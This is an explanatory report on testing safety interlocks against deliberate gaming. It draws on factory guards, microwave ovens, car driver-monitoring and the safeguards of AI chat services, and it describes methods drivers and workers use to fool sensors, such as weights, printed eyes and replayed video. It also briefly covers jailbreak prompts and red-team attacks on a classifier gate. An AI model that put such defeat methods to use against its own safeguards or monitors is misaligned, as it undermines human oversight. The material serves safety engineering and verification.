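# Verifying safety interlocks in AI-enabled products against deliberate gaming

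## What a safety interlock is and how it can be gamed

A safety interlock is a part of a product that blocks or stops a function unless it detects a stated safety condition. For example, door switches prevent a microwave oven from producing microwaves while the door is open. Factory machines have interlocks on their guards. Some drivers with a drink-driving record must blow into a breath-alcohol lock before the engine will start, and cars that steer themselves under supervision check whether the driver is paying attention. An interlock can also be entirely software, as when an AI chat service withholds some content from accounts it classifies as belonging to minors.

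People bypass interlocks that get in their way, for example by hanging a weight on a steering wheel so that the car registers a hand. Manufacturers can also cheat, by building a product that passes its approval test but behaves worse in ordinary use, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Verifying an interlock against gaming means testing and inspecting it to find out whether it withstands both kinds of cheating. Engineers have done this with switches and relays for decades, but they have far less practice with interlocks that depend on machine learning, where nobody has written down in full what the interlock should accept.

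### The four parts of an interlock

An interlock needs a condition, a sensor, a decision rule and an action. The condition is what must be true for the function to be safe. The sensor measures a proxy signal, which stands in for the condition. The decision rule turns that measurement into a yes or a no, and the action is what the product then does. Most problems with interlocks start with the proxy signal.

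On a factory machine, the condition is that nobody can reach the moving parts. A guard, such as a hinged door, keeps hands out, and the interlock senses whether the guard is closed. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, divides the sensor into three parts. An actuator on the guard (a cam, a shaped tongue, a magnet or a radio tag) moves with the door. An actuating system, such as a roller plunger or an inductive sensor, responds to the actuator, and an output system passes the result to the machine's controls. The machine cannot start while the guard is open, and if someone opens it during operation, the controls receive a stop command. Closing the guard allows the machine to run but does not start it. The switch detects the actuator, and it detects the door only because the actuator is attached to it.

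The running example is a car with partial driving automation, which steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep supervising. The interlock's condition is that the driver is attentive and able to take over. No sensor measures attention, so early systems measured torque on the steering wheel, because a hand on the wheel turns it slightly. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for Britain's vehicle standards agency, report that carmakers moved to cameras because there was evidence that drivers were subverting the torque check and because systems meant for hands-free use, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, had arrived. An infrared camera facing the driver tracks the head and eyes, and software estimates where the driver is looking.

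Gaze is a closer proxy for attention than torque, but it is still imperfect. Deans and colleagues summarise a 2024 review for the US road-safety regulator, in which Prendez and colleagues noted that a camera cannot detect that a driver's mind is wandering, or that a driver has looked at a hazard without seeing it.

Some driver monitoring only issues warnings. Under an EU rule that has applied to new vehicle types since July 2024, the car must alert a driver who looks down at the area where a phone would be for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. The driver is allowed to switch the warning off for the rest of the journey, so doing so does not defeat the system. The same kind of driver-facing camera becomes part of an interlock when a function depends on it. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a more automated system that lets the driver stop watching the road in some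 conditions, will not engage if the camera cannot capture the driver's eyes, for instance because of very dark glasses.

The software gate in an AI service has the same four parts. In ChatGPT, the condition for the unrestricted service is that the user is an adult. The sensor is a set of account signals. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the times of day it is usually used, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A trained model uses these signals to estimate whether the account belongs to someone under 18. If it estimates that it does, the service applies teen protections, which reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. A second interlock, which uses a different proxy, lets an adult undo a wrong estimate. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an outside firm checks the adult's identity with a live selfie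 or a government ID.

### What machine learning changes

An engineer can list every state of a guard switch and say what the machine should do in each, but nobody can do this for every image of a face. Instead, a developer collects many images that people have labelled "looking at the road" or "looking away" and fits a model to reproduce the labels. This model is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Its specification consists of the labelled examples, so what it should do with inputs unlike them can only be extrapolated.

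The 3.5-second threshold in the EU gaze rule is exact, but whether the driver's gaze was in the forbidden area during that time is an estimate, so the rule adds buffer time in tests to allow for measurement uncertainty. Drowsiness is even harder to measure. The EU's drowsiness rule sets the level at which a car must warn using a nine-point scale of how sleepy a person feels, so testers compare the system against a subjective reference.

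This causes errors, which affect some drivers more than others. Deans and colleagues found that it is still difficult to make camera systems work for all drivers, and known disturbances include sunglasses, facial hair and masks. The makers of one aftermarket fatigue monitor state that it does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. Published accuracy figures for image-based drowsiness detection range from about 72% to over 99%, but most come from laboratories with differing protocols, and in many of the datasets people acted out drowsiness, for example by pretending to yawn. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well these systems work on a tired driver at night.

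An interlock can wrongly permit a function when the required condition does not hold, or wrongly block it when the condition does hold. (Engineers also call these errors false positives and false negatives, but which is which depends on whether the classifier looks for the danger or for the safe state.) Changing the threshold for permitting the function makes one error less common and the other more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera system scores the driver's attention from 0 to 100 over each ten-second stretch of driving and lets the steering assistance continue only if the score reaches the threshold. Testers run it on 1,000 stretches with an inattentive driver and 1,000 with an attentive one.

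| Threshold | Inattentive stretches wrongly permitted | Attentive stretches wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 240 | 4 |
| 50 | 90 | 20 |
| 70 | 30 | 90 |
| 90 | 5 | 310 |

Raising the threshold can never increase the values in the middle column or reduce those in the right-hand column. No setting makes both small, so the developer needs a better sensor or classifier to achieve that.

The test also understates how annoying the strict settings are, because real drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose drivers are inattentive in 500 of 10,000 stretches of ordinary driving. At a threshold of 70, the system blocks 485 of the inattentive stretches, but it also blocks 9% of the 9,500 attentive ones, which is 855. Nearly two in three interventions are then for attentive drivers. At 50, that share falls to under a third, but three times as many inattentive stretches get through. Wrongly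 blocking drivers is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, since Deans and colleagues warn that false alarms may lead drivers to lose confidence in a system and deactivate it.

Developers of AI services make the same choice explicitly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a gate around Anthropic's Claude models, which uses classifiers to screen users' inputs and the model's outputs for dangerous content. The researchers tried combinations of thresholds and picked the one that caught the most attacks in their test set while keeping wrongful blocking within fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5% on one collection of multi-turn conversations. On 5,000 real conversations, the gate raised the refusal rate by 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which covers a later version, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of deliberate attack, no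 single method got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results seem to reflect a better classifier, not just a different threshold. The attack result is limited, however, because a method that worked on only a few of the eight questions would not count against it.

ChatGPT's age prediction makes both errors, treating some minors as adults and some adults as minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classed roughly 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would be some 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults placed in teen mode. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident, so in effect it accepts more wrongful blocking and relies on selfie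 checks to correct it.

### Faults and adversaries

Safety engineering developed to deal with things that break. An engineer estimates how often a spring will wear out or a contact will weld shut, and adds a second device in case the first fails. If each of two interlocks fails once in 10,000 door openings, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Microwave ovens follow this logic. The FDA, which regulates them in the US, explains in *Microwave Ovens* that every oven must have two independent interlock systems.

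Interlocks meant to be independent can fail together by accident. In an old notice, the FDA described an oven in which a loose connector welded itself to the neighbouring terminal, bypassing every interlock at once and letting the oven run with its door open. The manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the FDA judged the incident isolated. That reasoning is sound for an accidental fault, because if 2,500 ovens show no second case, the true rate is probably below about one in 800, and one loose connector doesn't make another more likely.

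Each step of this reasoning fails against an adversary, because reliability figures assume that failures are not aimed at the weak point. Someone who wants the oven to run with its door open will look for a place where one wire bypasses both interlocks, and multiplying the two small probabilities then no longer gives the chance that both fail. Once a driver posts a video of a trick, other drivers can use it on every car of that model.

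The same goes for a classifier's error rates. In the invented table, a threshold of 70 wrongly permits 3% of inattentive stretches, but the testers measured that rate on drivers who were not trying to fool the camera. It doesn't apply to a driver who finds a printed face or a pair of glasses that always scores 95, because that driver gets through 100% of the time.

So a designer needs separate measures against faults and deliberate defeat. The federal microwave rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, contains both. It requires at least two interlocks, which guards against faults. It also requires that at least one of them be out of reach of any part of the body and any object with a straight insertable length of 10 centimetres, and that a test magnet held against the oven not operate it. These requirements make sense only if someone might try to defeat the interlock. ISO's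 machinery standard likewise has one chapter on faults in the control system and another on design that minimises the motivation to defeat interlocks.

### Who games what

Of the three parties that matter, the operator is the person or business that uses or runs the product. Drivers and machine workers are operators, and so are the factory that owns the machine, the haulage firm that runs the lorries and the company that offers customers a chat service on somebody else's AI model. ISO counts both employers and employees as machine users, and a manager who tells a fitter to bridge a guard switch is as much an operator as the worker who tapes a magnet to it. Operators within a fleet can have different interests. For example, some driver-monitoring products alert the fleet manager as well as the driver, so one operator buys the device that monitors another.

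The maker designs the product and either has it approved or certifies it itself. One company can be both maker and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The verifier checks the maker's claims. A verifier is independent if its pay, access and freedom to publish do not depend on the maker's approval, and much official testing does not meet this standard. Deans and colleagues explain that for the EU's drowsiness warning, the maker runs its own validation study with at least ten participants and compiles a dossier. An outside technical service then assesses the dossier and carries out a procedure that the maker defined.

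An interlock can be gamed in two ways. The first is for the operator to defeat it in use, even though the product may be exactly what the maker described. The operator either fools the sensor, for example by putting a weight where a hand should be, or bypasses it, for example by bridging a wire or writing a prompt that gets past a chat model's safeguards. The second is test-specific behaviour, where the product looks safe under test but behaves differently afterwards, misleading the verifier. The classic form is software that a maker wrote to recognise the test, but with machine learning a difference between test and use can also arise in training without anybody having written it in.

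Each kind of gaming requires different evidence. To test whether operators can game the interlock, the verifier has to try to defeat it as a determined cheat would and see whether it still blocks. Such attacks can't rule out test-specific behaviour, because the interlock may work perfectly whenever it is being tested. To detect this behaviour, the verifier must compare how the product behaves under test and in use, or examine the code.

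### Two meanings of "defeat device"

The phrase "defeat device" now covers both kinds of gaming, but in emissions law it first referred to devices built in by the manufacturer. For heavy-duty engines, eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* applies it to an auxiliary emission control device (a design element that adjusts the pollution controls) that makes those controls less effective in conditions expected in normal use. There are exceptions, such as when the official test substantially includes those conditions or the engine needs protection against damage. The definition depends on the difference between test and road conditions, so a device can qualify even if no one fools a sensor.

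Elsewhere, "defeat device" means a product that an operator buys. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1313* (2024), titled "driver monitoring defeat devices", bans products designed to disable or interfere with a car's checks on its driver. The ban took effect on 1 January 2025 (California DMV, *Driver Monitoring Defeat Devices*, 2024). One such product was the Autopilot Buddy, sold to silence a Tesla's hands-on-wheel warning. The US road-safety regulator acted on it in NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY*. Emissions regulators also use the term in both senses. EPA (2020) uses it for aftermarket parts that bypass a vehicle's pollution controls, and BGR's *What Are 'Defeat Devices' And Why Are They Banned?* uses it for both steering-wheel weights and diesel cheating.

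From here on, "defeat device" means only what it means in emissions law, an element of the maker's own design. An aftermarket object that feeds an interlock a false signal is a "spoofing gadget," whatever the statute calls it.

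## Why operators defeat interlocks, and what makers must foresee

### What counts as defeat

Defeating an interlock means deliberately making it permit what it should block, whereas an error is unintentional. A worker who forgets to remove a spare actuator from a door switch after cleaning leaves the machine as unguarded as a colleague who left it there on purpose. A reminder on the control panel might help the forgetful worker, but it won't stop the colleague, who already knows the actuator is there.

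Sabotage is also deliberate, but a saboteur wants to cause harm, while someone who bridges a guard switch usually wants to keep the machine running without anyone getting hurt. Both may bypass the switch in the same way. A maker can remove the worker's reason for doing so by making the guard less of a hindrance, but that won't deter a saboteur.

Sometimes the maker provides a way past the interlock, and using it is a permitted override. DGUV's *Auswahl und Anbringung von Verriegelungseinrichtungen* (2014), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes three such releases for guards that lock shut. An escape release lets a person inside the danger zone get out without tools. An auxiliary release opens the guard from outside with a tool or key if the lock malfunctions. An emergency release opens it from outside without tools, but resetting it must take about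 as much work as a repair, which keeps people from using it routinely.

Some workarounds keep the protection. A worker who cuts the power and padlocks the switch before reaching past a guard has bypassed the interlock, but the safety condition still holds because nothing can move.

ISO's machinery standard defines defeat more narrowly. It covers reasonably foreseeable ways of bypassing or disabling an interlocking device, by hand or with readily available objects, so that someone uses the machine in a way the designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. These objects include screws, coins, adhesive tape, string, wire and spare actuators. Removing a switch with an ordinary screwdriver also counts. A forged radio tag that required an electronics laboratory to make would probably fall outside this definition, though it is still defeat in the broad sense.

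Some cases fall close to these borders. Suppose a patient is in cardiac arrest, and the hospital's software will not release a medicine until a nurse scans the barcode on the patient's wristband. Pressing an emergency button that records the reason is a permitted override. If two nurses check the patient's name and date of birth aloud, they have kept the protection by other means. Scanning a duplicate barcode stuck to the medicine trolley is defeat, and it leaves a record of a check that nobody made. The emergency may well excuse the nurse, but the interlock was still defeated. A hospital that finds duplicate barcodes on every trolley should ask why the wristbands are so hard to scan.

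A factory that tolerates a taped switch has joined the worker in defeating the interlock. The tape would be a permitted override if the firm had assessed the risk and put another safeguard in place for the job, but here nothing replaces the missing protection. A worker on the next shift who doesn't know about the tape faces the same danger without having defeated anything.

A driver who legally switches off the EU's gaze warning is not defeating it, but still loses its protection. If every driver in a fleet switched the warning off, a count of defeats would show no problem, so measuring how much protection remains in use requires counting switch-offs separately.

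### How often workers do it, and their reasons

The best evidence on why operators defeat interlocks comes from a study of German metalworking, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006). Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues carried it out for HVBG, a federation of accident insurers now part of DGUV. Their two questionnaires support very different conclusions.

The general questionnaire went to people at training centres and to inspectors, and 940 copies came back. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or workplace safety specialists. On average they estimated that just under 37% of safeguards on machines were manipulated, permanently or temporarily. Safety specialists employed in the plants estimated just under a third.

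The 37% is an estimate by people who know the field, not a count. Later accounts often leave this out. *Machine safety* (2012), an article in the German safety standards newsletter KANBrief, states that the study "has shown" the 37%. A press release from the insurers, which DGUV still carries, gives it as a share of machines, not of safeguards.

For the detailed questionnaire, inspectors visiting factories recorded 202 cases in which they found a manipulated safeguard or someone told them of one. The sample can't show how common manipulation is, because every machine in it had a defeated safeguard, and it probably contains too few software manipulations, which are harder to see. The average manipulation took about 12 minutes. Roughly three quarters needed no special tool or purchase, and respondents thought that 90% could be undone quickly, for example before an inspection. Old machines were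 a minority, since 58% dated from 1995 or later.

Many of the stated reasons concern time or output. When the 940 respondents explained manipulation in their own words, 22% of the answers named saving time, 14% time or performance pressure and 7% higher output. The machine workers in the 202 cases described similar benefits, and many also wanted to see the workpiece because the guard blocked their view. In about 9% of cases, the work could not be done without the manipulation. For about 30 to 40% of the machines manipulated for automatic running or set-up, there was no safe way to do the job.

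Workers also thought the danger was small. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the hazard from the manipulation at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The researchers attribute the gap to experience, because someone who has worked a thousand times without an accident concludes that nothing ever happens. They assume the experts' rating is close to the truth. Accidents or near-accidents had occurred on about 20% of the machines, which suggests the hazard was not low, although the study could not attribute all of them to the manipulation.

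Makers and managers were involved too. In 19 of the 202 cases, the maker's service staff had shown how to get round the safeguard, and in ten the machine came with the means to bypass it, such as a code or key. Nearly 60% of those questioned said their firm tolerated manipulation, and 14% said it was expected of them.

DGUV's research institute asked about the problem again between 2020 and 2022. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports that 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27.2%, including 10 percentage points where the defeat was permanent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 37% from 2006, which is for safeguards in metalworking, while the newer one is for machines in all sectors. In wood and metal firms alone, the newer estimate is 39.6%. Still, 57.3% of respondents thought that defeat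 had become rarer over the previous decade. The institute recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, among other channels, which may have attracted people already worried about the problem.

Workers mostly defeat safeguards during jobs that interrupt production. In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1% set-up and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. These jobs often require someone to watch the moving machine up close, which an ordinary interlocked guard prevents.

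### From reasons to a prediction

Haghighi's doctoral thesis from Montreal, *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (2020), presents a tool for estimating how likely workers are to bypass a safeguard. She drew 72 possible incentives for bypassing from the literature, sorted them into ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour, and corporate climate, and collected 82 preventive measures to go with them. For a given activity on a machine, the user records whether anyone is already bypassing the safeguard and rates the incentives present. The tool then gives the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high.

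*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) describes a trial in which five safety practitioners used the tool in four Quebec plants, covering 18 machines and 37 activities. Workers were bypassing safeguards in 20 of the 37 activities. The practitioners had chosen activities where they thought bypassing was likely, so this figure does not show how common bypassing is in general.

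The paper reports 82% satisfaction, the average share of "yes" answers on a feedback questionnaire. This measures whether practitioners found the tool usable, not whether its ratings are right. The trial could hardly have checked the ratings, because the tool already takes current bypassing as an input. A "moderate" rating means that incentives exist but nobody is bypassing the safeguard yet. Testing that prediction would require returning a year later to see how many moderate cases had turned into bypassing, and the paper describes no such follow-up. The tool seems useful as a checklist for finding grievances, but its probability levels remain only a plausible ranking.

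### How the standard deals with motive

The incentive assessment in ISO's standard came from DGUV's research institute and is simpler. It covers one machine at a time, and whoever does it should know how that machine runs. In DGUV's *MaSeM*, a free web application that implements the assessment, the user lists the machine's operating modes and protective devices, then every task people do inside each protected area. For each task, the user notes what someone would gain by defeating the device, such as higher throughput or a better view of the process. *Stop manipulation*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, shows the scale, which uses 0 for no benefit, + for a minor one and ++ for a substantial one.

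What happens next depends on the answers. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide to the previous edition from a maker of interlocks, sets out the order:

1. Apply the basic requirements for a sound interlock.
2. Ask whether a motive to defeat it is still foreseeable. If not, stop.
3. If so, try to remove or reduce the motive through the design, or through special modes for jobs such as setting, tool changing and fault finding.
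4. If a motive still remains, add measures that make defeat harder.

The 2024 edition of ISO's standard follows the same order, from system design to the method to additional measures, such as mounting the switch out of reach and fixing the actuator so that nobody can unscrew it.

A worked example, with invented numbers, shows why removing the motive comes before hardening the switch. A packing machine jams 15 times a shift. Each time, the worker has to stop the machine, wait for the guard to unlock, open it, clear the jam, close the guard and restart, which takes 2 minutes longer than reaching in would. The guard adds 30 minutes of work a shift, and "clear a jam" gets a ++. The maker then adds a slow-speed mode that lets the machine creep forward with the guard open while the worker holds down a button. Haghighi and colleagues suggest reducing the speed to, for instance, a quarter of normal.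 If clearing each jam now takes only 20 seconds longer than reaching in would, the extra time falls to 5 minutes a shift.

The table gives the hours a worker would gain over a year of 220 shifts by defeating the guard, after subtracting the time spent defeating it. The 12-minute figure is the average from the 2006 study.

| | Defeat takes 12 minutes, once | Defeat takes 2 hours, once | Defeat takes 12 minutes, every shift |
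|---|---|---|---|
| Guard costs 30 minutes a shift | 110 | 108 | 66 |
| Slow-speed mode, 5 minutes a shift | 18 | 16 | −26 |

Making the interlock ten times as laborious to defeat barely changes the gain, because the worker does that work once and benefits every day. The slow-speed mode removes more than four fifths of the gain. Hardening starts to matter when it forces the worker to repeat the defeat, for instance because the control system detects at each start-up that a switch has not changed state. If the machine also has the slow-speed mode, defeating the guard then takes more time than it saves.

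The arithmetic leaves out the view of the workpiece, the fear of being caught and pressure from a foreman, so it is reasonable for the standard to use a coarse scale of 0, + and ++ instead of minutes. Haghighi and colleagues also point out that the designer doesn't know the culture or stress level of the workplace where the machine will be used. The assessment can identify a strong motive but can't establish that anyone will act on it.

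### Nuisance alarms

Much of the burden that machine-learning interlocks place on operators comes from wrongful blocking and false warnings, known as nuisance alarms. Workers have the same problem with machines that stop for no good reason, and Haghighi and colleagues list unreliable guards and protective devices among the most frequent reasons for defeat in the literature.

The invented driver-monitoring camera scores ten-second stretches of driving, or 360 an hour. At a threshold of 70, it wrongly blocks 9% of attentive stretches, so a driver who never looks away would get about 32 false interventions an hour. That would fall to about 7 at a threshold of 50, and to between 1 and 2 at 30. An engineer who sees only the rates for inattentive drivers would choose 70, which hardly any driver would put up with.

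The errors would fall mostly on people whom the camera reads badly, for example because of sunglasses. These people would have the strongest motive to defeat the interlock, even though they were doing nothing wrong. They would also learn that the alarm means nothing and treat a correct alarm like a false one. Similarly, the German researchers found that long experience without an accident led machine workers to rate the hazard as low.

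The average false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how many operators will cheat. The rate among the tenth of users who get the most false alarms would be a better one.

### What the law expects makers to foresee

Product safety law covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a maker usually cannot excuse a taped switch by saying that it never intended this and that the manual forbids it. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, defines such misuse as use of a machine in a way the designer did not intend, but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

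DGUV's *Auswahl und Anbringung von Schlüsseltransfersystemen* (2026), on key-operated interlocks, explains that the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies to new machines from 20 January 2027. The Regulation defines foreseeable misuse almost as ISO 12100 does, but measures misuse against the instructions for use instead of the designer's intention. A prohibition in the manual therefore establishes only that the forbidden act is misuse, and the maker still has to ask whether people will predictably do it.

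The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, applies the idea to software. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The reference to other systems is new, and would cover someone who lets an AI agent click through a confirmation step designed for a human. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks from such misuse as well as from intended use.

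Makers of machinery fairly clearly have to foresee deliberate cheating, because ISO's standard builds foreseeability into its definition of defeat and lists coins and tape as examples. The older EU directive quoted in the 2006 study already required that safeguards not be easy to bypass. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* goes further. It treats a machine as unsafe if people have a strong incentive to defeat its safeguards, and it bars firms from operating such a machine. On this view, the incentive is itself a defect in the product, even if nobody has yet acted on it.

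The boundary of foreseeable defeat will move for newer interlocks. Spoofing a car's torque sensor with a weight might have counted as ingenious before anyone sold a device for it. Once people can buy a cheap spoofing gadget by post, it is about as readily available as a screwdriver, and a carmaker can no longer plausibly treat its use as unforeseeable. The same would apply to a prompt that gets past a chat service's safeguards and circulates on a public forum. ISO's list covers guard switches, so these cases extend it by analogy, but the logic of the definition supports the extension.

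### Do stricter interlocks cause more bypassing?

The evidence on motive is sometimes turned into an argument against strict interlocks altogether. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Operators defeat an interlock when the benefit to them exceeds the effort and the risk they perceive.
2. A stricter interlock costs them more in ordinary work, so defeating it brings a larger benefit.
3. Strictness does not make the interlock equally harder to defeat, or the danger more visible.
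4. So more operators will defeat a stricter interlock.
5. A defeated interlock protects nobody, so beyond some point more strictness means less protection.

Whether a stricter interlock stops more dangerous entries depends on how much more often workers defeat it. Suppose a lenient interlock stops 80% of dangerous entries where it is intact, and workers defeat it on 10% of machines. It then stops 72% of all dangerous entries. A strict one stops 95% where it is intact, but workers defeat it on 30% of machines, so it stops 66.5% overall. The strict interlock does better only if workers defeat it on fewer than about 24% of machines. These figures are invented, and neither German survey measured how strictness affects the rate of defeat. A stricter interlock could therefore stop fewer dangerous entries, but the surveys don't show how strict it would have to be.

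A strict interlock doesn't have to burden the user. A microwave door is as strict as an interlock can be, but it doesn't inconvenience anyone because nobody wants to cook with the door open. In DGUV's newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers. A light barrier stops the machine whenever a hand enters the danger zone and otherwise stays out of the way. The difference fits the view that a well-designed interlock can be both strict and easy to obey, but it isn't clean evidence, because the 2006 study notes that devices of this kind are also harder to defeat by simple means.

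A second, opposite objection is that some people will cheat however little the interlock hinders them. Only 3% of workers in the 2006 study saw manipulation as a sporting challenge, but almost a third regarded the safeguard as harassment and thought their machine needed none. In the newer survey, respondents estimated that 22.9% of machines had defeated safeguards in firms whose managers did not tolerate it, compared with 33% where managers did. Managers' attitudes seem to matter, though a correlation between two answers from the same person is weak evidence of cause. Many safeguards are defeated either way, and only making the interlock harder to fool helps in those cases.

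How a maker should keep operators from defeating an interlock depends on what the operator wants. A machine worker wants finished parts, and the guard slows the work, which a better design can fix. A drink-driver with a breath-alcohol lock wants to drive after drinking, which the lock exists to prevent, so making it more convenient won't remove the motive. A driver-monitoring camera has to work for both kinds of operator. Fewer false alarms would satisfy an attentive driver whose glasses trigger them, but wouldn't deter one who wants to watch a film. For that driver, the maker has to assume a determined attempt and build a sensor that withstands it.

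## How sensors are fooled and how designs resist it

A driver who wants to watch a film while the car steers itself has to produce the signals an attentive driver would produce, and each proxy for attention can be faked in some way.

### What each proxy signal leaves out

Steering torque is a proxy for hands on the wheel, but a weight or a knee can turn the wheel slightly, and a hand can rest on it without turning it. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied people driving a 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose monitoring then relied on torque. Among the mildest warnings for which video showed the driver's hands, just over half came while at least one hand was on the wheel. Drivers silenced 126 of 3,858 warnings by moving the wheel with a part of the body other than their hands.

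A driver-monitoring camera uses a face as a sign that a driver is present and gaze as a sign of attention, much as a seat sensor uses pressure as a sign that someone is sitting there. Software that tracks only the head misses drivers who look away by moving just their eyes. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026), a protocol from the European car safety rating programme Euro NCAP, calls this "lizard" movement; in "owl" movement, the head turns first and the eyes follow. Eye tracking can detect lizard movement, but a picture of eyes may be enough to fool it.

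### Five kinds of manipulation

Manipulations differ in the part of the interlock they attack, and so in what can stop them.

Blocking a sensor helps the operator only if the product keeps running without the sensor's signal. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reported in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that a BMW system did not react when the camera lens or the driver's face was covered.

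Substitution leaves the sensor working but gives it a false object to detect, such as a weight on the steering wheel or a doll's head in front of the camera. On a factory machine, someone can insert a spare actuator into a door switch so that it registers an open door as closed.

A replay attack uses a recording of a genuine signal. For example, a small screen in front of a driver-facing camera can show a loop of somebody blinking. An attacker can also insert images between the camera and the computer. Peri and Wool (2024) did this with road-facing cameras in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, adding fake stop signs to the video stream so that the car would stop.

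A driver can fool the system without a fake object by learning how long it waits before warning and giving an accepted response just often enough to avoid the warning.

Altering the software removes the check itself. Electrek (2026) describes apps and dongles that sellers market for unlocking video playback in a moving Tesla.

Electrek describes a clip in which a folded $20 bill over a Tesla's cabin camera passes the driver-monitoring check. The bill may block the camera's view, or the software may mistake Andrew Jackson's portrait for a driver. Tesla would need to know which, because a rule that stops the car's automation when the camera is covered would address only blocking.

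### The tests of 2021 and 2022

*Turns Out You Can Trick All Driver-Assist Systems, Not Just Tesla's* (Oliva, 2021) summarises the magazine Car and Driver's 2021 closed-course tests of 17 vehicles, one from most major brands. With the steering assistance on at 60 mph, the testers took their hands off the wheel. Cadillac, Ford, Volvo, Toyota and Lexus systems shut off within 21 seconds, while Hyundai's took 91 seconds, during which the car travelled 1.5 miles.

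The testers then strapped an ankle weight to the wheel. It fooled most of the cars but not the BMW and the Mercedes, whose wheels sense touch instead of torque. Glasses with eyes printed on them fooled Cadillac's Super Cruise, which relies on an infrared camera. A tester then climbed over to the passenger seat with the assistance running. This worked in every car, though most needed a weight on the driver's seat. According to Carscoops, the Cadillac carried on for only 18 seconds with nobody behind the wheel.

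Car and Driver showed that a trick worked on a given car, but did little to show how well the different kinds of monitoring compared. *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), from the American motoring association AAA, compared two cars that monitored the driver only through the steering wheel with two that used an infrared camera. Four researchers drove each car on a California toll road at 63 mph, by day and by night, behind a lead car and with a spotter in the passenger seat. They kept their hands off the wheel and looked either at its lower edge with the head up, or down towards the centre console. At each warning they looked up and held the wheel for about five seconds, then looked away again. Each run lasted ten minutes.

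In another ten-minute run, the researchers tried to prevent any warnings, using only their hands, heads and eyes. AAA did not publish their methods. The table shows how long they could stay disengaged between warnings. The times in the middle column are calculated from the increases AAA reports.

| Monitoring | Looking away, no attempt to evade | Trying to evade warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel only (Hyundai Santa Fe, Tesla Model 3) | about 57 seconds | 5 minutes 39 seconds |
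| Infrared camera (Cadillac Escalade, Subaru Forester) | about 7 seconds | 2 minutes 15 seconds |

The cameras did better than the wheel-based systems against both ordinary inattention and deliberate evasion, but evasion weakened them more. It multiplied the time between warnings by about 19 for the cameras and about 6 for the wheel-based systems. This reduced the cameras' advantage from a factor of eight to two and a half, so a tester who measured only ordinary inattention would have overestimated their advantage against someone trying to beat them.

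The 2 minutes 15 seconds overstates how inattentive these drivers were, since they had to glance at the road now and then to avoid warnings from the camera. The 5 minutes 39 seconds is, if anything, too low, because some runs in the wheel-based cars produced no warning in the whole ten minutes, and the length of the run limited the average. In three of the four cars the researchers evaded warnings for longer at night. AAA thinks this was because they had already practised by day, and an owner would have months to practise.

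These results are now out of date for the cars tested, and Tesla's system has changed the most. The Model 3 that AAA drove had a cabin camera, but its software did not use it for monitoring. Monitoring during supervised self-driving now relies primarily on the cabin camera, according to Tesla's release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.8.3.10*. Teslarati reports that the latest Teslas detect occupants with a cabin radar instead of seat sensors, which should make it harder to pass off a weight on the seat as a person. In June 2026, Tesla released an update with better eye-gaze tracking, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026).

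### Drivers who learned the timing

AAA's researchers set out to evade the warnings, while Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and MIT, observed ordinary drivers who had not been asked to do so. They lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial driving automation and recorded them for a month, during which the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

Autopilot's warnings came in stages, starting with a silent message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did not respond, the car sounded alerts, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could end the sequence by nudging the steering wheel or turning a scroll wheel on it.

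| Week | Mildest warnings per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

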